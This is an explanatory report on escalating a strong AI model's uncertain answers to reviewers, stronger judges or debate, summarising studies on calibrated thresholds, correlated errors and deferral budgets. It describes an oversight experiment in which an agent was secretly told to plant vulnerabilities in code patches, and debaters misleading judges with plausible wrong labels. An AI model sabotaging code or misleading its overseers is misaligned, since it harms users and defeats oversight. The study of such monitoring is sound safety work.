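With the steady reviewer, the operator should escalate the hard cases, where the model is also least confident. With the struggling reviewer, the operator should escalate the medium cases and keep the hard ones, which can't be done with a threshold on confidence alone.

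Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations where confidence is a poor guide, and they tested each with pairs of image classifiers.

**A specialist verifier.** One experiment paired a general classifier with a larger one trained on every dog picture in the collection but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. Flagging by low confidence sent the specialist many pictures without dogs, which it classified less accurately than the general classifier did. When the larger classifier had trained on all the pictures, flagging by confidence worked about as well as rules that accounted for the larger classifier's ability.

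The 72% in the running example could also come from a specialist's reviews. Suppose 400 of the flagged questions concern memory handling and 600 concern other subjects, and the strong model is right on 70% of each. A memory specialist gets 380 of the 400 right (95%) but only 340 of the 600 (57%), for a total of 720. She removes 100 errors from the memory questions and adds 80 to the others, a net reduction of 20. Escalating only the memory questions would remove all 100 errors without adding the 80, and would take 40% of the reviews. We cannot use the model's confidence to pick out those questions, because its accuracy is the same in both groups.

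**Noisy labels.** The researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. Both classifiers then did no better than chance on those categories. The smaller one had low confidence on them, so a confidence rule kept passing them to the costlier model, which was no more accurate. Questions with no settled answer have the same effect. If a customer asks whether a program is "secure enough", the recorded answer may depend mainly on who recorded it, and a second opinion costs money without being any more likely to match it.

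One experiment changed the mix of cases between training and testing. The classifiers trained on 500 pictures of each common category and 50 of each rare one, then faced all categories equally often. The larger classifier did better on the rare categories, but the smaller one's confidence did not show which pictures the larger one would help with most. The software firm could face a similar shift if a release brought many questions about a programming language that was rare in the model's training data. The model's confidence might stay high while its accuracy dropped.

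The operator can instead estimate the difference between the tiers directly. Each calibration case that both tiers have judged is scored +1 if only the next tier was right, −1 if only the strong model was right, and 0 otherwise. A small predictor then learns to estimate this score from the strong model's output alone, so it can be used on new cases without consulting the next tier. In all three situations, choosing which cases to escalate with such predictors worked better than choosing the same number by confidence. The predictors learned not to escalate cases from the randomly labelled categories.

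However, when the larger classifier had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, its strengths became harder to predict, and a small network trained this way did well on its training cases but poorly on new ones. If nothing in the model's output indicates when the next tier will be wrong, the predictor can do no better than confidence. All the experiments used images, and the second tier was always another classifier. An operator whose next tier is a person would have to pay for a human verdict on every calibration case, and a few hundred verdicts may support only a simple rule, such as "escalate memory questions".

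### How much a stronger judge adds

The closest measurements of the gain from escalation come from research on AI systems that judge other models' answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) studied JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. When JEV's highest probability was below a threshold, the case went to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model that cost 277 times as much per judgment.

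The hardest of their main tests was JudgeBench, where the judge sees two answers to a question in a field such as mathematics or coding and must pick the correct one. On 270 pairs not used to set the threshold, JEV alone was right 81.3% of the time and GPT-6 alone 93.0%. The combination escalated 65% of the pairs to GPT-6 and reached 92.2%, closing 94% of the gap between the two judges at two-thirds of GPT-6's cost. Escalating a random 65% would have closed about 65% of the gap on average, so using JEV's confidence to choose the pairs accounted for the rest. On RewardBench, where most pairs are easier, the combination escalated a quarter of the pairs and was 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, because the two judges made different mistakes.

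A breakdown of 4,850 judgments from three benchmarks is more useful to an operator because it gives both judges' accuracy on flagged and unflagged cases. A case counts as flagged here if JEV's confidence was below 0.9.

| | Unflagged (3,744) | Flagged (1,106) |
|---|---|---|
| JEV is right | 94.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 is right | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| Gain from escalation | −0.3 points | +7.3 points |

This looks much like the running example. Anyone who assumed that GPT-6 would keep its 94.4% on the flagged cases would have expected a gain of nearly 27 points. Escalating those cases still gained 7.3 points, and escalating the unflagged cases as well would have achieved nothing. Part of GPT-6's drop comes from faulty answer keys. One of the researchers rechecked a subset of the judgments without seeing the official labels or the judges' verdicts. On HaluEval, a benchmark about whether evidence supports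 an answer, 24 of the 26 rechecked items on which both judges had been marked wrong had labels that the evidence did not support.

JEV was a cheap judge that passed cases to a much stronger one, which is the reverse of a strong model asking a person. The study shows that a system can identify which of its verdicts to escalate, but it can't show that the next judge will be better, because the researchers deliberately chose a stronger one.

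### When both tiers make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found less benefit from the same first stage. They had JEV and three lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and compared the grades with human ones. From each of seven sets of texts graded mostly on ordered scales, they took the 12 errors JEV was most confident about. The language models gave 252 usable verdicts on these cases, and 96.0% repeated JEV's wrong answer. About 50% would have matched if the judges' errors had been unrelated. The language models also tended to repeat the errors of Perplexity's Decider, a second system of JEV's type, with 86.5% of verdicts matching against an expected 48%.

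Escalation therefore did little for accuracy. When the flagged cases went to the lower-priced models, no combination that started with JEV beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On most sets of texts, though, a combination matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

A confidence rule would not escalate JEV's most confident errors, so the 96% doesn't measure how well the language models would do on flagged cases. It does mean that lowering JEV's confidence in those cases, or escalating every case, would have fixed few of the errors. A random audit of unflagged cases by one of those language models would also miss most of them.

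Some of the "errors" are also disputable. On the sets with several human graders, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the graders disagreed. The judges may all have interpreted a criterion in one reasonable way and the human graders in another. But disagreement among the graders can't explain the repeated errors on cases where they were unanimous.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On JudgeBench, JEV scored about 12 points below its receiver, and most questions had a definite answer that more reasoning could find. On the rubrics, JEV was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 4 of 27 comparisons, so there was little accuracy to gain, and the judges also shared many of their mistakes. In both studies, the combination mostly matched the better judge at a lower cost and seldom beat it by much. That is not enough for an operator who already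 has the strong model's answers and needs the next tier to improve on them.

A verifier may also be right on 95% of ordinary questions but only 72% of flagged ones because it shares the strong model's mistakes. Suppose the strong model was right on 700 of 1,000 flagged questions. The verifier gets its usual 95% of those, or 665, but corrects only 55 of the model's 300 errors, for a total of 720. Sending it different subjects will not help, as it would with the memory specialist, so the operator needs a verifier that makes different mistakes from the strong model.

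Finding one may be getting harder. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The correction for chance matters because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they match on 91% instead, they have covered half the distance between 82% and 100%, and an older measure called error consistency gives them a score of 0.5:

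(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The researchers' own measure, CAPA, has the same form, but it uses the probabilities that models assign to each option and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model only with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

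Each of nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, students improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. These correlations come from multiple-choice tests on older models and don't show what happens if a developer deliberately makes a verifier different. Gorbett and Jana's finding that the best verifiers came from another model family still stands, but buying from a different developer may not be enough, so an operator should count how many of the strong model's errors the verifier corrects.

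### Debating only the uncertain cases

Debate can also make good answers worse, which is a reason to reserve it for flagged cases. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had models decide whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or is unrelated to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability for each label. Two debaters then argued for the two most likely labels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, read the debate and decided.

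| | Cases debated | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate every case | 2,407 | 249 | 236 | +13 |
| Debate only if the top probability is 70% or less | 332 | 84 | 48 | +36 |

If the debates on those 332 cases went the same way in both conditions, debating the other 2,075 changed 165 answers for the better and 188 for the worse. Baba and Chudziak explain that the initial answer was usually right when the model was confident, and a debater that had to argue against it could mislead the judge with a plausible case for a wrong label.

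The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The average score over the three labels (macro-F1) was 0.562 with no debate, 0.561 with debate on every case and 0.585 with selective debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 when asked directly, without debate, so most of the improvement might come from consulting a stronger model. The researchers also chose the 70% threshold on the same essays they used to report the result, and they did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

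Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found that debate also corrected some answers and spoiled others in six sets of questions, three of them about images. On medical questions, debate corrected 11.9% of all answers and turned 6.6% from right to wrong. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 19.1% and 14.0%, so the new errors cancelled nearly three-quarters of the corrections. Debate also used three to five times as many tokens as a single answer.

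They then built a trigger for debate that doesn't rely on confidence alone, since wrong answers often came with high confidence. A single model answers the question, argues for an alternative answer and rates its confidence in each. A small classifier uses 41 features of this text, including hedging words and signs of contradiction, and triggers a debate if its score is low enough. This cut token use by up to 92% and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%, depending on the dataset and the comparison method. However, the classifier's training labels record only whether the initial answer was right. By the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, the better target would be whether a debate would fix the answer, since some wrong answers stay wrong after debate.

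In contrast, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) bases its trigger on the model's confidence in the words of its final answer instead of an overall confidence rating. A leading model answers alone, and the system stops there unless one of those words had a low probability or the probability was spread across several possible words. If either happens, the system consults other models one at a time, beginning with a challenger, until the leading model's confidence is high.

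Yoa and colleagues use earlier theory to explain why selection should help. When similar models exchange opinions as equals, their average belief in the right answer does not tend to rise, so a simple vote does as well. Debate helps when at least one participant starts with a correct answer that can persuade the others. Under the assumptions of their proof, selective debate raises accuracy by at least *u* × *r* × *d*, where *u* is the share of uncertain cases, *r* is the chance that a consulted model has the right answer in those cases, and *d* is how much the leader's accuracy improves when one does. If these are 20%, 50% and 30%, accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. The proof also assumes that debate does no harm on average when no consulted model has the right answer. Operators should check this assumption, because 48 of the 332 debates on uncertain essay cases changed a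 right label to a wrong one.

All three systems use debate to produce better answers. None has a weaker judge supervising stronger debaters, and in the essay experiment the judge was the most capable model involved. Their results support debating only the uncertain cases. They don't show whether a person could judge a debate between models that know more than she does, or how often such a debate would end in an obfuscated argument.

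### A blind test of the next tier

None of these results can tell an operator what its own reviewers will add, but a fairly small test can. It compares the strong model and the next tier on the same cases:

1. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged cases from the same period, for example 200 of each.
2. Mix them and remove the flags, the confidence scores and anything else that distinguishes the two groups.
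3. Have the next tier judge every case under normal working conditions, with the usual tools and time limits and the option of reporting that it cannot tell. Record how long each case takes.
4. Obtain the correct answers from a source that is independent of both tiers.
5. Compare the two tiers' accuracy, the reviewing time and the rate of disagreement, separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

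Hiding the flags matters because a reviewer who knows that the model doubted an answer may look harder for mistakes, or reject a sound answer because she expects it to be wrong. If reviewers normally see the strong model's answer, the test should follow their usual procedure, including any step such as recording a provisional verdict before reading the answer. Otherwise the result will not apply to everyday escalations.

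Testing the reviewer on unflagged cases too shows whether she is worse on flagged cases than on ordinary ones, and whether the flags pick out cases that benefit from review. In the running example, the model is right on 97.8% of unflagged questions. A reviewer who is right on 95% of them would add 250 errors a day if the operator sent her all 9,000 and used her verdicts. Li and colleagues collected verdicts on both kinds of case in a live trial on 570 new pairs of answers. GPT-6 first judged only the pairs that JEV escalated, then judged the rest.

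Independent answers are the hardest part to obtain. For the software firm, they might come from running an attack against the changed program, from a security report published months later, or from two outside specialists with several days per case. The specialists should not see either tier's verdict, and they should review cases where the tiers agree as well as cases where they disagree, because any mistake the tiers share will be in a case where they agree. A second language model is a poor source if it tends to make the same errors as the strong model. The operator can also add cases with planted flaws, but should report those separately, since planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

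The most informative result is a count of the answers each reviewer corrected and spoiled. On 200 flagged cases, of which the strong model got 60 wrong, the two reviewers from the beginning of this section might produce these results:

| | Reviewer right on 85% | Reviewer right on 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 40 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 of 140 | 7 of 140 |
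| Gain from escalation | 15 points | 2 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | 8 to 22 points | −2 to 6 points |

The interval is calculated from the cases where exactly one tier was right. If a reviewer corrects *a* answers and spoils *b* in a sample of *n*, the gain is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*. A sample of 200 is enough to show that the better reviewer is worth having, but it would take about 860 flagged cases to show whether the other one helps at all. A sample that large is seldom worth paying for, because a gain of two points would be too small to justify most reviews.

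Without the correct answers, the weaker reviewer could look like the better one. She changes fewer right answers to wrong ones and disagrees with the model less often, which a manager might take as a sign that she and the model are both reliable. But low disagreement on flagged cases can mean that the model was right, that the reviewer defers to it, or that both make the same errors. The manager can tell which explanation is correct only by using the independent answers.

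The operator should calculate *c* in the escalation rule from the time reviewers spend on flagged cases. If flagged cases take 40 minutes and ordinary ones 15, *c* should be the cost of 40 minutes. The operator should also compare gains by subject and by reviewer, since the average gain may be small even when a specialist does very well on part of the work. If a difference appears in only 20 or 30 cases, the operator should check it on a second sample before relying on it.

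Cases that the system flagged because the weak supervisor could not check them need a different standard. The strong model may be right on 95% of these, so even a good reviewer has little room to improve on it, and one who is right on 90% would make the answers worse if her verdicts replaced the model's. The test should judge her on whether she detects the few wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. The operator can require her to point to a specific flaw that someone else can confirm before rejecting an answer.

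### Cases that no tier can settle

The reviewer will be unable to decide some cases, and for some of these the operator will find no independent answer either. The operator should report the number of such cases separately. Leaving them out would make the next tier look more capable than it is, and counting them as errors would penalise the reviewer for admitting that she could not tell.

A judge's confidence doesn't help identify these cases. Li and colleagues asked JEV and two language models whether general chatbot replies contained made-up information, without giving them any reference text to check against. The judges agreed with human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold would have helped, and the more expensive model was hardly better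 than the cheaper one. More reliable signs are an even split among qualified experts, or one expert giving a different verdict on the same case a month later. Agreement doesn't prove that a case is settled, since experts can all miss the same thing.

Under the escalation rule, a review isn't worth paying for when neither tier is more likely than the other to be right, because *q* − *p* is zero. But the case is still unchecked, so the operator's default action becomes permanent.

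Sometimes the operator can replace the case with one that somebody can check. The engineer may not be able to confirm that the upload change is safe, but she could ask the strong model for a simpler version that checks the length of every file in one place, or run the program where a crash cannot affect anything else. When neither is possible, the operator should keep the answer out of the training data, because any label would be a guess. The operator should also save a sample of these cases and try them on each new verifier, mixing in some settled cases to test whether the verifier's confident verdicts are reliable.

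## Setting the threshold and the escalation budget

An operator can decide how many cases to escalate in two ways. It can set the highest error rate it will tolerate among unreviewed answers and escalate enough cases to stay within that limit. Or it can estimate what errors and reviews cost and escalate only the cases where a review would save more than it costs. The two methods often give different numbers, so it is worth working out both.

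### An error target for accepted answers

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a method for the first approach. They built it for language models that judge which of two replies people would prefer, but it suits any system with a confidence score and a calibration set. The operator chooses a target error rate and a small probability, δ, of missing it. The search for a threshold then goes as follows:

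1. Begin with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, so that the system accepts only its most confident answers.
2. Count the calibration cases it accepts and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors with probability δ.
4. If the bound is within the target, loosen the threshold a little and repeat. At the first threshold where the bound exceeds the target, stop and use the previous one.

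Suppose the software firm in the running example wants at most 3% of unreviewed answers to be wrong, with 90% confidence (δ = 10%), and has 1,000 calibration cases.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 13 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 19 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 930 | 24 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
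| 0.70 | 950 | 28 | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The search stops at 0.75, so the firm uses 0.80, which flags one case in ten. If the firm had relied on the observed error rate, it would have chosen 0.70, where the true error rate could easily be above 3%.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of choosing a bad threshold at or below δ, because the search can choose one only if it wrongly passes the first bad threshold it tests. An operator who instead tried every threshold and kept the loosest one that looked acceptable would have many chances to be misled by luck. The starting threshold must also accept enough cases, because even with no errors, the bound does not fall below 3% until the system has accepted 76.

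Jung and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times, each time drawing 500 calibration cases at random and checking the resulting threshold on other cases. The target was agreement with the majority of human raters on 90% of accepted pairs of summaries.

| Method | Pairs accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Take GPT-4's confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Go by GPT-4's observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
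| Use the upper bound, with two cheaper models before GPT-4 | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the upper bound instead of the observed rate nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target and reduced the share of pairs accepted by only two percentage points. On chat replies, taking GPT-4's confidence at face value met an 85% target in one run in a thousand.

People also disagreed more on the cases the judges declined. On average, 81.5% of raters sided with the majority on declined cases, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. Escalating a declined case to a person will therefore not always produce a settled answer.

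A small calibration set leads to more escalations. If the firm had only 500 calibration cases with similar error rates, a threshold of 0.90 would pass, with 7 errors in 400 accepted cases (a bound of 2.9%), but 0.80 would fail, with 10 errors in 450 (3.4%). The firm would then have to escalate 2,000 cases a day instead of 1,000, which would cost an extra $20,000 a day at $20 a review. Another 500 calibration labels would therefore pay for themselves within a week, even at $200 each.

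### More candidates and more tiers

Confidence is less reliable when a model chooses among many answers, because the model spreads its probability over all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the choice into two steps.

The first step uses conformal prediction, as Bary and colleagues did to choose experts, but applies it to ranks. With 99 calibration cases, the operator records the right answer's rank in each case and takes the 90th smallest. If that rank is 3, the shortlist is the top three answers.

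The system then measures the margin between its choice and the next-best candidate on the shortlist. It starts with a strict margin and loosens it to find the smallest one at which no more than 10% of accepted choices are wrong, counting only cases where the shortlist contains the right answer. Together, the two steps guarantee that at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of accepted choices are right. This guarantee also requires that a stricter margin doesn't make the shortlist less reliable, an assumption that tests support but cannot prove.

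With ten candidates and a target of 81%, the two-step method met the target in 90% to 97% of random splits of the data, depending on the model and dataset. The single-step method met it in only 48% to 79%. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to cases where errors do not fall steadily as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found such cases even with two candidates and GPT-4 as the judge, and proposes training a small network to produce a better confidence score.

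But failures this large are surprising, because a fixed-order search should stop too early when the relationship between confidence and errors is uneven. That would waste reviews but still meet the target. An operator should therefore check any calibrated threshold on fresh cases before relying on the proof.

Li and colleagues also tried chains of models in which each tier has its own threshold and passes the cases it cannot accept to the next. One chain used models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, in that order. On summaries, it settled 81% of cases, and the largest model settled only 29% of those. Used alone, the largest model settled 70% of all cases. The chain met the target in 94% of splits. An operator would still need a person to judge nearly a fifth of cases, and almost a fifth of the accepted choices could be wrong.

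When several tiers each have a threshold, an operator may want to search for the best combination. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates two thresholds together. Its judge first assesses an answer from memory, then with web search results if it is unsure. If it is still unsure, it flags the case for a person, although the paper does not implement this last tier. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the search tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases.

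They therefore also report a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With δ at 5% and 2,500 pairs, this correction raises the number of error-free accepted cases needed to certify a 3% error rate from 99 to 356. An operator with few labels would do better to list a few pairs from strict to loose and test them in that order.

### A harm target for actions

An agent that edits code or sends payments needs a rule for overriding its actions as well as its answers. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) set a target for the share of actions that turn out to be harmful and adjust the rule after every action instead of fixing it in advance.

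At each step, the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The agent gives each action *a* a score for usefulness, *U*. A group of weaker overseers also scores each action, and its penalty, Δ, is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system carries out the action with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*)

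The number λ sets how much weight the system gives the overseers' concerns. When λ is zero, those concerns don't affect the agent's actions, and when it is high enough, the system always chooses the fallback. After each action, the system observes the harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target harm and η is the step size.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which is a harm rate of one in twenty. This works even if the cases change over time or an adversary picks them. Early on, however, the rate can be well above the target. After *n* actions, it is at most

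α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the value at which the system always falls back. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 3, the limit after 300 actions is 8.7%, not 5%.

The main test used 300 real software issues. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The quickest patch, which was always honest, served as the fallback. For comparison, the last column below gives the calculated expected result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the thorough patch and the fallback, in the proportion that causes the same harm.

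| Policy | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Always use the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but it could have done so with poor overseers by falling back more often. With the actual overseers' advice, it solved less than one percentage point more issues than with the random mix, or about one or two in 300. An operator who adopts this method should track how much useful work gets through as well as the harm rate.

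The method needs a fallback that never does harm and a report after every action of whether it caused harm. Late reports weaken the limit by *D*/*n*, where *D* is the longest delay, counted in actions. For a firm that handles 10,000 cases a day and learns of harm a day later, this term takes 100 days to shrink to one percentage point. Overman and Bayati also warn that a target for the long-run rate is a poor fit for extremely rare catastrophes.

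### What a calibrated threshold leaves out

The guarantees for fixed thresholds assume that the calibration cases come from the same source as the cases in use. Jung and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by calibrating on replies from some chatbots and judging replies from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Switching chatbots is a mild change compared with adding a new programming language or retraining the strong model, and the operator should draw a new calibration set after either of those.

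The target also applies only on average. Suppose the weak supervisor could check 800 of the 900 accepted cases in the firm's calibration set, and those 800 contained 8 errors, while the 100 it could not check contained 11. The overall error rate is 2.1%, but it is 1% among the cases the supervisor could check and 11% among those it could not. An operator who worries about uncheckable cases should calibrate a separate threshold for them, using enough cases to make the bound useful.

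For those cases, the labels have to come from the next tier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the strong model's errors and wrongly rejects 1% of its correct answers. If 4% of the accepted answers are wrong, she will report an error rate of 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 3%, and the firm will wrongly believe that it has narrowly met its target.

If the firm knows both of the reviewer's error rates, it can correct the figure:

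true error rate = (reported rate − 0.01) ÷ (0.5 − 0.01)

An upper bound of 2.9% on the reported rate then becomes 3.9% on the true rate, but the firm can measure those error rates only on settled cases. Without such a correction, the guarantee means only that the model will usually agree with the reviewer. That was the aim in the experiments by Jung and colleagues, where human preference was the standard, but it is not enough for a security question.

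The closest formal treatment of fallible labels is a second result from Overman and Bayati, which allows for mistakes in the reports of harm. If the mistakes average out to zero, the limit gains an extra term, which shrinks as the number of actions grows. But a reviewer who shares the model's blind spots makes mistakes in one direction, which don't average out to zero.

### A budget from costs

An operator can't tell from an error target whether the reviews are worth their price. That requires measuring how much escalation helps with different kinds of flagged case, preferably in a blind test of the next tier. In the running example, the better reviewer removes 150 errors a day from the 1,000 flagged cases, but she helps more with some kinds of case than with others. Suppose an error costs the firm $200 and a review costs $20.

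| Flagged cases | Gain per review | Errors removed | Value of a review | Net value of a review | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25 | 100 | $50 | $30 | $12,000 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 45 | $30 | $10 | $3,000 |
| 300 | about 0.017 | 5 | $3.33 | −$16.67 | −$5,000 |

Under the optimal deferral rule, a review at these prices breaks even when its gain is $20 ÷ $200, or 0.10, so only the first 700 of the 1,000 cases are worth sending. Reviewing those 700 yields a profit of $15,000 a day, compared with $10,000 for reviewing all 1,000. A manager who looked only at the average gain of 0.15 across all the cases would see no reason to stop at 700.

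If the firm has room for only 400 reviews, it should use them all on the first group. One more review would then be worth $10 net, and the firm could pay up to $30 for it, for example in overtime. Once the firm can review 700 cases, extra capacity is worth nothing.

The cost of an error is usually the least certain number here, but the firm may not need to know it exactly. The second group is worth reviewing if an error costs more than $133, and the third if it costs more than $1,200. If the cost is anywhere between those figures, the best budget is 700 reviews. The firm does need to be able to tell the groups apart before the review, for example by subject.

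If the firm releases the 300 answers that are not worth reviewing and 50 of them are wrong, 250 of its 9,300 unreviewed answers will be wrong, or 2.7%. That is still under the 3% target, but the firm would have to calibrate again to certify it. If the target and the costs conflict, the firm can refuse to answer some questions, pay for reviews at a loss, or accept that it cannot afford to meet the target.

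The break-even rule would also eliminate random audits. Only about 2% of unflagged answers are wrong, so even a perfect auditor would gain just $4.44 per review. But the audit supplies the error rates used in the calculation, so the operator should reserve reviews for it before ranking other cases. An audit of 300 cases a week takes about 43 reviews a day. If the firm can do only 400 reviews a day, the audit displaces escalations that would have removed about 11 errors a day. In return, the firm would find out if a new version of the model had doubled the 200 errors that reach customers unflagged.

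### Two higher tiers

With two higher tiers, the best route is the one with the lowest total expected cost. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) describe each expert's cost as a penalty for being wrong plus the price of the consultation.

Suppose the strong model is right on 70% of a group of cases. An engineer at $20 per case is right on 85%, and a panel of specialists at $150 per case is right on 97%. If the engineer reviews every case and sends the panel the 20% she finds hardest, 94% of the answers are right and the average cost is $50 per case.

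| Cost of an error | Keep the model's answer | Engineer only | Engineer, then panel if needed | Panel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $60 | **$50** | $62 | $156 |
| $1,000 | $300 | $170 | **$110** | $180 |
| $5,000 | $1,500 | $770 | $350 | **$300** |

The accuracies are the same in every row, and only the cost of an error changes the best route. Above about $3,300 per error, the engineer's review is no longer worthwhile as a first step, because the errors she lets through cost more than the panel time she saves. An operator who always escalates cases one tier at a time will miss this.

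If the panel can take only ten cases a day, the operator should give it the ten where it saves the most compared with the next best route. These may not be the cases the model is least likely to get right, since the engineer may handle some of those well.

Learning which expert suits which case is expensive because standard methods query every expert on every training case. DeSalvo and colleagues developed a method that queries at most one expert per case. It keeps a set of routing rules that fit the verdicts so far, picks an expert at random, and is more likely to request her verdict when those rules disagree about whether to send her the case. It weights each verdict by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in a weighted audit.

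In experiments, the method matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the expert queries. But it assumes that the correct answer to every training case is already known, so an operator still has to pay for a calibration set before using the method to save on expert verdicts.

### Errors that cannot be undone

The break-even calculation doesn't work for an error that destroys a customer's only copy of its data. The calculation is based on the assumptions that a hundred wrong answers at $200 each are as bad as one that costs $20,000, and that good work tomorrow can make up for a mistake today. Neither assumption holds for such an error.

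The average risk per action can fall even as a catastrophe becomes almost certain. Suppose an agent learns as it goes, so that its first action has a 1/2 chance of causing a catastrophe, its second 1/3, its third 1/4 and so on. Over the first 999 actions, the risk averages only 0.65% per action, and that average is still falling. But the chance that the agent has caused no catastrophe is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1000, or one in a thousand.

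In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when an agent can keep this total risk low. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The agent never learns how risky an action was, but it can apply what it has seen to similar situations. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, the extra risk of copying it in another is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

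Their first result is negative: in general, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often over time is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small regions and let the right action in each region be independent of the right actions in the others. An agent that rarely asks will never have asked in most of the regions, so it has to guess there.

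For example, suppose the agent takes a million actions across 10,000 regions and can ask the mentor 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 regions get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. With the distances scaled in the simplest way, each wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and the average risk is 1 in 40,000. Over about 450,000 wrong actions, the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

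The second result is positive. If the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both fall towards zero. (Learnable here has a technical meaning, based on standard measures of how complicated the policies in the class can be.) The agent in the proof asks in two situations:

- at random, with a fixed probability at every step;
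- whenever its situation is unlike every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

Otherwise it follows a policy drawn from the class, favouring policies that have matched the mentor so far. The random questions, like a random audit, can reveal mistakes in situations that look familiar.

The proof shows only that the agent's rate of asking falls slowly. When each situation is described by *n* numbers, the upper bound on this rate shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps for *n* = 1 and about four trillion times as many for *n* = 10. Real agents may do much better than this worst-case bound, but an operator cannot use it to predict when the questions will nearly stop.

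The agent also becomes only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. This is a serious restriction when a strong model escalates to a less knowledgeable person.

The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent's actions affect its later situations and requires it to do useful work as well as avoid disaster. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking for help both still fall to zero, without resetting the agent to a safe starting point.

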